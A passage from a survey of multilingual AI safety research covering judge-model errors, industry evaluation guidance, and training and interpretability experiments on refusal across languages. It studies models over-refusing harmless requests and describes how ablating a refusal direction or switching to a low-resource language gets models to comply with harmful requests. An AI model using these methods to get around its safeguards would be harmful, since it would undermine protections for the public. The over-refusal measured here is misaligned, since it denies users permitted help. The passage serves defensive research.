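| Japanese | 18.9% |

These figures may combine disagreement over whether a response was acceptable with disagreement over whether it was a refusal. The French team reports 97% agreement on acceptability, which is hard to reconcile with 8.3% disagreement unless the latter includes disagreement over refusals.

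The Japanese team published full counts for 400 responses from each model, covering the crime, privacy and intellectual property prompts.

| Label | Model 1, people | Model 1, judge | Model 2, people | Model 2, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 81 | 41 | 30 | 11 |
| Refusal | 152 | 67 | 224 | 150 |

The judge missed 40 of the 81 unacceptable responses from Model 1 and 19 of the 30 from Model 2. It never marked a response unacceptable when people had accepted it, so all its errors on acceptability made the models look safer. It also missed more than half of Model 1's refusals.

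The effect on a reported gap depends on how the judge's errors differ between languages. Let p be the true rate of unacceptable responses, s the share of them that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

r = s·p + f·(1 − p)

For Model 1 in Japanese, the judge caught 41 of 81 failures (s ≈ 0.51) and wrongly flagged no safe responses (f = 0). If the true failure rates were 20% in Japanese and 10% in English, a judge that caught every English failure would report about 10% in both languages, hiding the gap. If it missed half the English failures too, it would report about 10% and 5%, halving the gap in percentage points but preserving the ratio. A judge with a high f in one language can also create a gap where there is none. The Kenyan team found that the judge wrongly flagged some safe responses in Kiswahili.

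A disagreement rate limits the size of the error in a judge's acceptability rate but does not show its direction. If the judge and the annotators disagree about the acceptability of 15% of responses, the judge's rate can be off by up to 15 points, about as much as the largest gap in overall acceptability between English and any other language. Vij and colleagues calculated their acceptability rates from the human labels, so the judge's errors do not affect them. Such errors could distort the results of a translation audit that relies on a judge checked only in English.

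The judge most often made mistakes when a response opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of the response. It also rejected a Farsi ballad about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition but accepted the English version, in which the hero had a Western name instead of an Afghan one.

The human labels also have problems. Annotators could see the judge's labels and which model they were marking, which may have biased them towards the judge's view and inflated the measured agreement. Farsi and Telugu had one annotator each. Korean had four reviewers, who often disagreed with one another and sometimes reversed their own decisions. The French annotator considered one answer detailed enough to help a wrongdoer, while the English annotator accepted a similar answer. The institutes still attribute more than 80% of the mismatches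 between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers.

### Tests for weapons and cyber risks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published the issue brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The brief describes current coverage and recommends practices for tests whose prompts are too dangerous to publish, but it contains no new test results.

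The Forum says safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. It cites no data for this, though its members include companies that do such training. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests for weapons and advanced cyber risks are mostly in English. The Forum says it is unclear whether worse results outside English come from the model, the filters around it or both. It therefore wants developers to test the model and the finished product separately, because the remedy depends on the cause.

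The Forum also wants these tests to measure uplift, meaning how much more a user can do with the model than with the resources they already have. Measuring uplift is stricter than checking whether the model refuses, because a model can comply and still give useless help. The comparison needs a baseline in the same language, such as what a person could find by searching the web in that language.

Anthropic ran uplift tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes graders' estimate that expert teams' submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Repeating such a test in Telugu would require specialists fluent in the language, and the Forum names the shortage of such people as one of the main obstacles.

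The Forum proposes three tiers of language coverage: full testing in high-priority languages, basic testing in a second group, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. Tests of deliberate attacks should cover more languages, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary users need. The same reasoning would also apply to constructed languages and to text generated by a rule, although the brief discusses neither.

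The Forum recommends that native speakers write test prompts from scratch and that developers validate a judge model separately in each language. It also recommends that developers avoid a single overall score and report results by language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how much the raters disagreed. The Japanese counts above support the advice on judges. The Forum also cites the joint exercise, but says that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, when they translated about 700 English prompts into nine.

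However, the Forum favours keeping the prompts private and publishing only the methods and aggregate results, because translators, translation services and annotation platforms can all leak dangerous material. This is reasonable for prompts about weapons, but it means outsiders cannot check a translation or repeat a test.

### The New Delhi commitments

The Forum cites the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 as recognition that languages other than English need better evaluations. Companies announced the commitments at a summit in India. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers among the participants. Fortune (2026) reported that the commitments are voluntary.

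One commitment concerns evidence about how people use AI. Under the other, organisations and governments will collaborate on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, according to the Indian ministry's account quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

Tech Policy Press describes this as a clear but nonbinding requirement that companies run multilingual evaluations. The ministry's wording is weaker, since a company can help build a dataset without testing its own models on it. The ministry also says the aim is to make AI effective for people in different languages and cultures, which a company could pursue by testing general ability without ever measuring whether its model refuses harmful requests.

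### Developers' system cards

System cards, the reports that developers publish about the testing of new models, vary in which languages they cover. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic ran a shortened set of single-question safety tests in English only, and the model gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic tested seven languages, including Arabic. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of that card, reports an overall harmless response rate of 97.84%, with minimal differences between languages.

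That is a better result than most academic audits have found. But if it is an unweighted average over seven languages, six could be at 100% and the seventh at about 85%. The description "minimal differences" makes a gap that large unlikely, but measuring the gap would require rates for each language. In the same test, Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal drugs, a weakness that the overall result doesn't show.

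Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than that of Opus 5, again mainly because of prompts about illegal substances. The model rarely refused harmless requests. Anthropic writes and updates its own prompts for these tests, so researchers without access to them cannot repeat the measurement or judge how natural the translations are.

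Developers can, however, give testers access that academic auditors lack. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable is the version with stricter filters. When the filters block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An outsider who sent Fable cybercrime requests in Hausa might therefore be scoring the filters and Opus 4.8 as well as Fable. A tester with access to the model alone could separate their effects, as the Forum recommends.

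Anthropic has versions of its models with reduced safety training, and used one to measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign. The same kind of model could help to show whether a released model is refusing harmful requests in a low-resource or constructed language or failing to understand them. If the version with reduced safety training gave competent harmful help in that language and the released model did not, safety training would be the likely reason. If neither could help, the released model's low attack success rate would probably reflect poor understanding.

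## Training experiments that add safety data in more languages

### Training in one language at a time

In a training experiment, researchers choose the safety examples themselves, so they can tell whether a model refuses in Slovenian because of Slovenian examples or English ones.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran safety training experiments in twelve European languages. To start from a model that seldom refused, they used versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that others had altered to remove refusals. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, gave harmful help with 59% of the test requests on average.

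The RefusEU dataset contains harmful requests that language models wrote in each language, covering 14 types of harm such as fraud and hate speech. The ordinary Llama-3.1-70B wrote a refusal to each request, and an altered version complied with it. Two safety classifiers then checked the pairs. The dataset has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests per language.

The researchers used these pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). They trained a separate copy of the 8B model in each language and tested every copy in all twelve. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for six of the training languages. The third column averages the published rates for the eleven languages not used to train that copy.

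| Training language | ASR in that language | Average ASR in the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 (Latvian) |
| French | 1.1 | 3.7 | 13.4 (Italian) |
| German | 1.2 | 6.2 | 16.3 (Latvian) |
| Polish | 3.4 | 8.6 | 19.6 (Latvian) |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 16.0 | 26.6 (English) |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 22.0 | 35.0 (English) |

In all 132 combinations of a training language and a different test language, training lowered the ASR. Even training in Latvian, which carried over least to other languages, cut the English ASR from 75% to 35%.

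Safety training in English carried over best to other languages. In seven of the other eleven languages, including Polish, Lithuanian and Latvian, the model trained only in English had a lower ASR than the model trained in the language itself. This is evidence against the idea that each language needs its own safety data, at least for this model and these requests. One possible reason is that the model is most capable in English and so learns more from English examples.

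Krasnodębska and colleagues also conclude that refusal transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. The benefit looks small compared with that of training in English. The attack success rate in Czech was 5.6% after training in Polish and 2.4% after training in English. In Spanish, it was 2.1% after training in Portuguese and 0.4% after training in English.

All these rates come from test requests much like the training requests, with the same types of harm and styles of attack. The two classifiers that filtered the training pairs also labelled the test answers, and a third model settled disagreements. The researchers therefore also used two outside tests of toxic text, where every trained model stayed below 5%, compared with about 20% for the altered models.

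### English alone or twelve languages

The researchers then compared four mixes of training data on the 8B model and a 70B model. The next table gives the average ASR in percent for the six languages they class as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and the six they class as low-resource, including Polish and Czech.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
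|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (altered model) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Meta's released model | not published | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

In Krasnodębska and colleagues' results, training on all twelve languages gave the lowest ASR only for the 70B model. The 8B model had a lower average ASR over the twelve languages after English-only training (2.5%) than after training on the full mix (3.5%). The paper nevertheless states that the full mix gave the lowest ASR for both models.

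The main conclusion, that safety training in English alone is not enough, therefore rests on the results for the 70B model, where the evidence is good. After English-only training, the 70B model still gave harmful help with 19.8% of the requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. The full mix reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. But the full mix had twelve times as many pairs, so part of the improvement may come from the amount of data. An English-only run with 34,668 pairs would have separated the effect of adding languages from the effect of adding data.

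The 70B model may have transferred refusal less well than the 8B model because it nearly always answered in the language of the question. After English-only training, the share of answers that the 8B model gave in the language of the question dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Like the models that answered Telugu prompts in English, it may therefore have relied on its English refusals. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B similarly refused almost always with one English sentence, whatever the language of the request, and its ASR never exceeded 2%.

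Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been further trained on RefusEU. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, in nine languages other than English, of which RefusEU covers only Italian. The model's average ASR was 0.0%, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it was also 0.0% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese individually.

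That would be very strong transfer if the model still answered harmless requests. RefusEU contains only harmful requests, and the preferred answer is always a refusal, so training on it could teach a model to refuse almost anything. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested general ability and found that scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed, although the 8B model wrote less fluently and accurately in low-resource languages. They did not report how often the models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

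### Supervised fine-tuning in two and five languages

Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, got much less consistent results with English and Italian. They used small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, most of which were less safe in Italian than in English. They trained some models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on English safety data and others on safety data in both languages.

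English-only SFT sometimes did not improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian data did not reliably fix this, because bilingual SFT repeatedly did worse than the other methods tested. Prompt instructions, which do not change the model's weights, were generally effective.

In the RefusEU experiment, by contrast, English-only training cut the 8B model's ASR in Italian from 64% to 3%. This experiment used DPO instead of SFT and started from a model that had lost its refusals, which left a lot of room for improvement. A released model already refuses most harmful requests, and fine-tuning it on a new set of refusals may disrupt its developer's safety training.

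In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) that writes out a chain of thought in the user's language before it answers. The training data was about 1,000 safety examples, each with written reasoning that leads to the answer. Al Sahili tested the model in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The table shows the average percentage of safe answers on two sets of harmful prompts.

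| Training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| English examples | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6 | 84.2 |

Most of the gain over English-only training came from translating the prompts. Translating the reasoning as well, which Al Sahili emphasises, added only 2.1 points on one set and 1.0 on the other, which could easily be noise from a single training run. The model with translated reasoning also often did better in English than the English-only model. Al Sahili suggests that repeating the same lesson in several languages makes a model less dependent on particular English phrases, but the model may also simply have seen more examples. Al Sahili did not measure over-refusal, so here too some of the gain may be a greater readiness to refuse.

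Two studies from 2024 had been more optimistic. Li, Yong and Bach stated their finding in their title, *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. Toxicity mitigation means making a model less likely to write text such as insults and slurs, a narrower aim than teaching it to decline harmful requests.

The other study, *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), taught refusals directly in many languages. It fine-tuned a model with 13 billion parameters to follow instructions in 101 languages. For safety it used context distillation, in which a model answers harmful prompts under an explicit instruction to be safe, and developers then train a model to give such answers without the instruction. Human experts judged that this reduced harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78–89%. This percentage reduction does not show how many harmful answers remained.

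### How MSafeTemp turns one request into many

Neuwinger and colleagues also intended MSafeTemp, the collection used in the 60-language audit, as a source of training data, because native speakers could not write enough of it for dozens of languages.

A language model, Gemma-4-31B, makes the same kind of template as in the audit, with a labelled gap for each harmful term. As an invented example, a request might become "Where can I buy [illegal drug] without my parents finding out?" A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template makes sense on its own and keeps the original intent.

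Gemma then translates the words around the gap. GPT-OSS checks the meaning, the language and the position of the gap. If it finds an error, Gemma repairs only the faulty words. Gemma also writes two paraphrases, so each request has three templates in each language.

Next, Gemma fills the gap in three ways:

- With harmful terms, up to five per template, which gives as many as 15 harmful prompts per request in each language.
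- With local terms, such as a drug known mainly in one country, where they fit.
- With harmless terms, such as "a birthday present" in the invented example.

GPT-OSS then validates the finished prompts. In early versions, the judge model sometimes reasoned that a prompt was harmful and then gave the opposite verdict. The researchers now ask it several yes-or-no questions, and a program combines the answers.

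Harmless prompts were much harder to produce than harmful ones. The final check rejected only about 1% of the harmful prompts, but the judge rejected 48% of the harmless candidates for the training collection and 39% of those based on the HarmBench test requests. About three-quarters of the rejected HarmBench candidates were still unsafe. Many requests are apparently worded so suspiciously that changing the object does not make them harmless.

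The training collection covers 44 languages and comes from 2,500 requests in WildGuardMix. The researchers reserved 500 of these requests, and everything derived from them, for testing. They also tested on the HarmBench prompts, which cover 60 languages and were not used in training.

### Fewer harmful answers and more refusals

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned four released models that their developers had already safety-trained. In the SFT stage, refusals of harmful prompts made up about a tenth of the training mix, by weight, and answers to harmless prompts made up about a sixth. The rest was general instruction data.

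For the DPO stage, the researchers collected several answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and paired a good one with a bad one. For Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, 91% of the 58,272 pairs concerned harmless prompts, because the model almost never complied with harmful ones after SFT. DPO therefore mainly taught it to stop refusing harmless requests.

The table shows the results on HarmBench prompts, in percent, averaged over the languages.

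| Model | ASR, released | ASR after SFT | ASR after DPO | Over-refusal, released | Over-refusal after SFT | Over-refusal after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

Apertus-8B improved on both measures. Apertus-v1.5 already refused nearly all harmful requests, and it benefited mainly from a drop in over-refusal from 23.2% to 6.0%. Its ASR rose slightly after SFT and then fell after DPO, so SFT on a large multilingual dataset did not always make a model safer.

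Olmo-3-7B shows most clearly the trade-off between giving fewer harmful answers and refusing more harmless prompts. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the released model gave harmful help with 215, compared with 43 after SFT and 29 after the DPO stage that followed. Out of 1,000 harmless prompts, the released model refused 27, compared with 284 after SFT and 198 after DPO.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, the trained Olmo would, at these rates, give about 19 fewer harmful answers and refuse about 1,700 more harmless requests. The increase in refusals would be much smaller in real use, because the harmless test prompts copy the wording of harmful ones and most everyday requests do not.

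The extra refusals were almost all in languages other than English. Olmo's over-refusal rate barely changed in English, from 10.3% to 10.1%, but rose from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian and from 0.2% to 38.9% in Hungarian. Before the training, Olmo refused harmless requests less often in most other languages than in English, but afterwards it refused more often in most of those languages than in English.

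On the main measure, ASR, Olmo got worse in one language. Its ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although Amharic was among the training languages. Before this training, the released model may have written too little usable Amharic to give harmful answers. If the training improved its Amharic faster than its refusals, harmful answers would increase. ASR in Amharic fell for Apertus and Llama, so the data alone probably did not cause Olmo's increase.

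For Llama, the size of the trade-off depends on the test. Its over-refusal rate barely rose on the HarmBench-based prompts, from 4.5% to 5.3%, but it rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, an English set of borderline prompts. Some of the new refusals are reasonable, since a judge model the researchers ran on OR-Bench classified about 20% of the prompts as harmful. Apertus-8B's score on the same test fell from 82.6% to 34.6%.

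The researchers also applied the same training to the pretrained Apertus-8B, before any safety training by its developers. The resulting model had an ASR of 1.5% and an over-refusal rate of 7.7%, close to the results from the released version, so the developers' safety training added little to the effect of MSafeTemp for this model.

### Losses in mathematics and on toxic text

All four models became worse at mathematics. The next table compares the released models with the versions after SFT and DPO. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Higher scores are better on both. PolyTox measures how often a model writes toxic text in several languages, so lower scores are better.

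| Model | GSM8K, released | GSM8K, trained | MMLU, released | MMLU, trained | PolyTox, released | PolyTox, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 80.2 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 64.0 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.0 | 76.2 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 63.6 | 4.4 | 6.1 |

Llama lost 15.5 points on GSM8K and 8.4 on MMLU, which most developers would consider too much. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data caused the losses, and some of their other runs support this. When they fine-tuned five pretrained models on the safety data alone, four scored above their starting GSM8K score or within a point of it, and the fifth, Apertus-8B, lost several points. The pretrained Apertus-v1.5 scored 67.6 before SFT, 66.8 after SFT on the safety data alone and 58.0 after SFT on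 the full mix.

The general data did reduce over-refusal. After SFT on the safety data alone, Apertus-v1.5 refused 67% of a set of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 5% when the general data was included. Better general data might therefore preserve a model's mathematical ability while still limiting over-refusal, but the study tested only one mix.

Apertus-8B and Llama ended up slightly worse on PolyTox than their released versions, and Apertus-8B had been much worse after SFT alone, at 11.7. Yet both models had become far better at refusing harmful requests. Refusing to help with a crime and keeping slurs out of ordinary text seem to be partly separate skills, and the MSafeTemp examples mainly train refusal.

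### Sixteen languages left out of the training

HarmBench prompts exist in 16 languages that are not in the MSafeTemp training data: Armenian, Basque, Belarusian, Bosnian, Catalan, Galician, Georgian, Hausa, Icelandic, Irish, Luxembourgish, Maltese, Nepali, Urdu, Welsh and Zulu. The table gives the average ASR in percent for these held-out languages and for the 43 training languages other than English, before the training and after both stages. The study has no results for the trained Olmo on localised prompts.

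| Model and prompts | Training languages, before | Training languages, after | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, translated | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B, translated | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, translated | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |
| Apertus-8B, localised | 10.5 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, localised | 30.4 | – | 18.2 | – |
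| Llama-3.1-8B, localised | 14.0 | 0.7 | 10.5 | 1.3 |

The held-out languages improved almost as much as the others. After training, the largest gap between the two groups was 1.2 points. On translated prompts in the held-out languages, all three models also had a lower ASR than an unmodified Qwen3.5-9B, which had an ASR of 5.0%.

Many of the held-out languages have a close relative in the training data. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, for example, and Galician to Portuguese. Basque is a better test because it has no known living relative. ASR in Basque fell from 13.7% to 1.7% for Apertus, from 15.0% to 4.0% for Olmo and from 29.2% to 1.5% for Llama. This is good evidence that refusal can carry over between languages without similar words or grammar, at least when the model already has some ability in the new language.

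Training helped Apertus less in two held-out African languages, where its ASR fell from 12.4% to 9.7% (Zulu) and from 11.1% to 6.9% (Hausa). Its average over the other held-out languages was 1.4% after training, close to the 1.1% for the training languages. In Yoruba, which was in the training data, its ASR fell from 26.7% to 1.2%. Direct training may therefore matter most for languages that a model knows poorly, although three languages are too few to be sure, and the other two models showed this contrast less clearly.

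Over-refusal also carried over. In Irish, it rose from 3.5% to 12.0% for Apertus, from 4.4% to 27.1% for Olmo and from 0% to 14.8% for Llama. Some of the fall in attack success rate in the held-out languages probably comes from the models refusing more often in general.

Neuwinger and colleagues also did not test training on English alone. They always used 44 languages, so they cannot say how much of the improvement in Basque or Welsh depended on the other 43. The RefusEU results for the 8B model suggest that English examples alone might have produced much of it.

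### How reliable the labels are

Human raters accepted 91% of MSafeTemp's "harmful" labels but only 65% of its "harmless" ones. The doubtful "harmless" labels matter more for training than for the audit, because training teaches a model to answer the prompts labelled harmless. If many of those prompts are actually harmful, the model learns to comply with some requests it should decline.

The labels also make the rise in Olmo's over-refusal hard to interpret. If the raters were right, 350 of every 1,000 "harmless" prompts are questionable. The trained Olmo refused 198 per 1,000, so all of those refusals could in principle be justified. Because the prompts were the same before and after training, the increase from 27 to 198 shows that Olmo became much more willing to refuse, but not how many of the new refusals were mistakes. The 65% is also a rough figure, since the raters made only 600 judgments.

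One GPT-OSS model validated the training data, and another judged the trained models. To check whether using the same model family affected the results, the researchers had two Llama-based judges label 5,000 of the answers from Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The full training also reduced harmful answers according to both new judges' labels. On HarmBench prompts, the reduction for Apertus was 8.4 points with the original judge and 6.5 and 13.1 points with the new ones.

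The judges agreed less about individual answers, mainly because the original judge was stricter. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For one of the new judges, kappa was 0.53 in English and 0.31 in low-resource languages. The direction of the main result is therefore well supported, but the exact rates in low-resource languages are less certain.

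When the researchers counted only complete refusals, most of the over-refusal that SFT had added in these two models also disappeared, because the models had mostly given partial or heavily qualified answers. The check did not include Olmo, which had the largest increase in over-refusal.

### Are reward models near chance in low-resource languages?

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger objection in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*. They argue that safety training after pretraining cannot work in low-resource languages at all, partly because reward models are only 49–50% accurate at choosing between two answers in these languages, which is no better than chance.

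If the figure is right, it is a serious problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose that a reward model picks the better answer with probability a, and that each comparison pushes the language model towards the answer picked. On average, the net push towards the better answer is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

With 70% accuracy this is 0.4. With 50% accuracy it is zero, and more training does not help.

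However, the evidence for this figure is thin, because Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies and did no experiments of their own. Many of their figures on harm come from *The Language Barrier*, the 2024 experiment with translated preference data, and this one may too. If so, it describes particular reward models from 2024, not reward models in general. Other claims in the review also need checking against their sources. For example, it cites a 2024 study for a result about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, and later gives what appears to be the same result for GPT-4.

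Even if the figure is correct, it does not show that all safety training after pretraining fails, because neither SFT nor DPO needs a separate reward model. In the MSafeTemp experiment, which used only these two methods, the ASR in Yoruba fell from 16–27% to 1–3% for Apertus, Olmo and Llama. Lucas and colleagues recommend building safety into pretraining instead, and say that context distillation at that stage reduces harm by 78–89%. Üstün and colleagues reported the same numbers for Aya, which they made by fine-tuning a pretrained model. If Aya is the source, the result is evidence that safety training after pretraining can work.

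Judge models can be inaccurate, as the joint exercise showed in Japanese. A judge that is inaccurate in Yoruba could approve bad training examples and then miss the resulting failures in the test. No Yoruba speaker checked the MSafeTemp prompts. A few hundred answers labelled by Yoruba speakers would show how far to trust the low rates there.

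## Measurements of how models represent harm in different languages

The training experiments show that refusal can carry over to a language as unlike the others as Basque, but they measure only a model's answers. To find out why refusal does or doesn't carry over, researchers have examined the numbers a model computes between reading a request and answering it. They want to know whether a model uses a single representation of harm for all languages or one tied to English.

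### Hidden states and layers

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each of the model's layers then updates every hidden state with information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the hidden state of the last token reflects the whole request, and the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers.

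A hidden state is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, where prompts that the model processes similarly lie close together. A property of a prompt, such as its language or whether it is harmful, may correspond to a direction in this space. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0.

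A model may represent harm and refusal separately. It could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so evidence that languages share a representation of refusal is not necessarily evidence that they share a representation of harm.

### The refusal direction in fourteen languages

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the same direction works across 14 languages. They machine-translated a set of English prompts and, for each language they studied, computed

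r = (mean hidden state of harmful prompts) − (mean hidden state of harmless prompts)

from 128 prompts of each kind. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to single prompts, so r mainly reflects what the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack. The researchers did this at several layers and token positions, and kept the version that affected refusal most.

Removing the English refusal direction from the hidden states while the models were running made them comply with many more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to nearly 90% or higher in almost every language tested. Adding the direction reduced compliance to almost zero in most languages. These interventions show that the direction affects refusal and does not merely accompany it.

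The main exception was Yoruba, where Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests before any change, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B cut compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba and to 0% in most other languages.

The similarity between languages may be partly due to how Wang and colleagues chose their prompts. They computed each direction only from harmful prompts that the model was likely to refuse. If the model failed to detect that a Thai request was harmful, that request was probably left out of the Thai average. The result shows that refusals work in much the same way across languages, but it does not show how often the model refuses in each language.

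Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Transfer was asymmetric and depended on how well safety training had worked in the language the direction came from. Even when two languages had similar directions, the intervention did not always carry over equally well between them.

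### Weaker separation outside English

Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel, but that harmful and harmless prompts overlap more outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well points fall into groups. For a single point x, the score is

s(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance from x to the other points in its own group, and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The score for a whole set of points is the average of s(x). It is close to 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

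The table gives the silhouette score for harmful and harmless prompts, with the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, score | Llama, compliance | Qwen2.5-7B, score | Qwen, compliance | Gemma-2-9B, score | Gemma, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.39 | 9.6 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 13.5 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
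| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0 | 0.21 | 21.0 | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9 | 0.20 | 14.9 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9 | 0.29 | 74.0 | 0.23 | 56.6 |

English has the highest score in all three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation is a key reason harmful requests succeed in other languages. The Yoruba results do not fit this well, because in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-highest score but by far the highest compliance. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones, which can produce a moderate score.

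Another possible explanation is that the two groups are well separated but both lie where the model does not refuse. Some of the Yoruba answers counted as compliance may also have been confused, because the researchers' classifier sorted answers only into refusals and compliance.

### The layer where prompts group by meaning

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the silhouette score differently, to test whether a layer organises prompts by language or by meaning. They translated a set of questions into several languages and recorded the hidden states at every layer. They then grouped the same hidden states once by meaning, putting all translations of a question together, and once by language, putting all questions in a language together.

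Suppose, as an invented example, that the Swahili version of a question is on average 2 units from its translations and 5 units from the nearest other question. Its score for meaning is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. If it is on average 6 units from the other Swahili prompts and 5.5 from the prompts in the nearest other language, its score for language is (5.5 − 6)/6, or about −0.08. At this layer, the prompt's position depends much more on its meaning than on its language.

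Yang and colleagues define the "semantic bottleneck" as the layer l with the largest difference between the two average scores:

bottleneck = the l that maximises S_meaning(l) − S_language(l)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for language is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end, where the model prepares output in a particular language. The score for meaning does the reverse. The bottleneck is layer 14 of 32 in this model and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the seven models for which the researchers report its position, it lies 44% to 68% of the way through the layers. They found it in much the same place with each of three translation tools.

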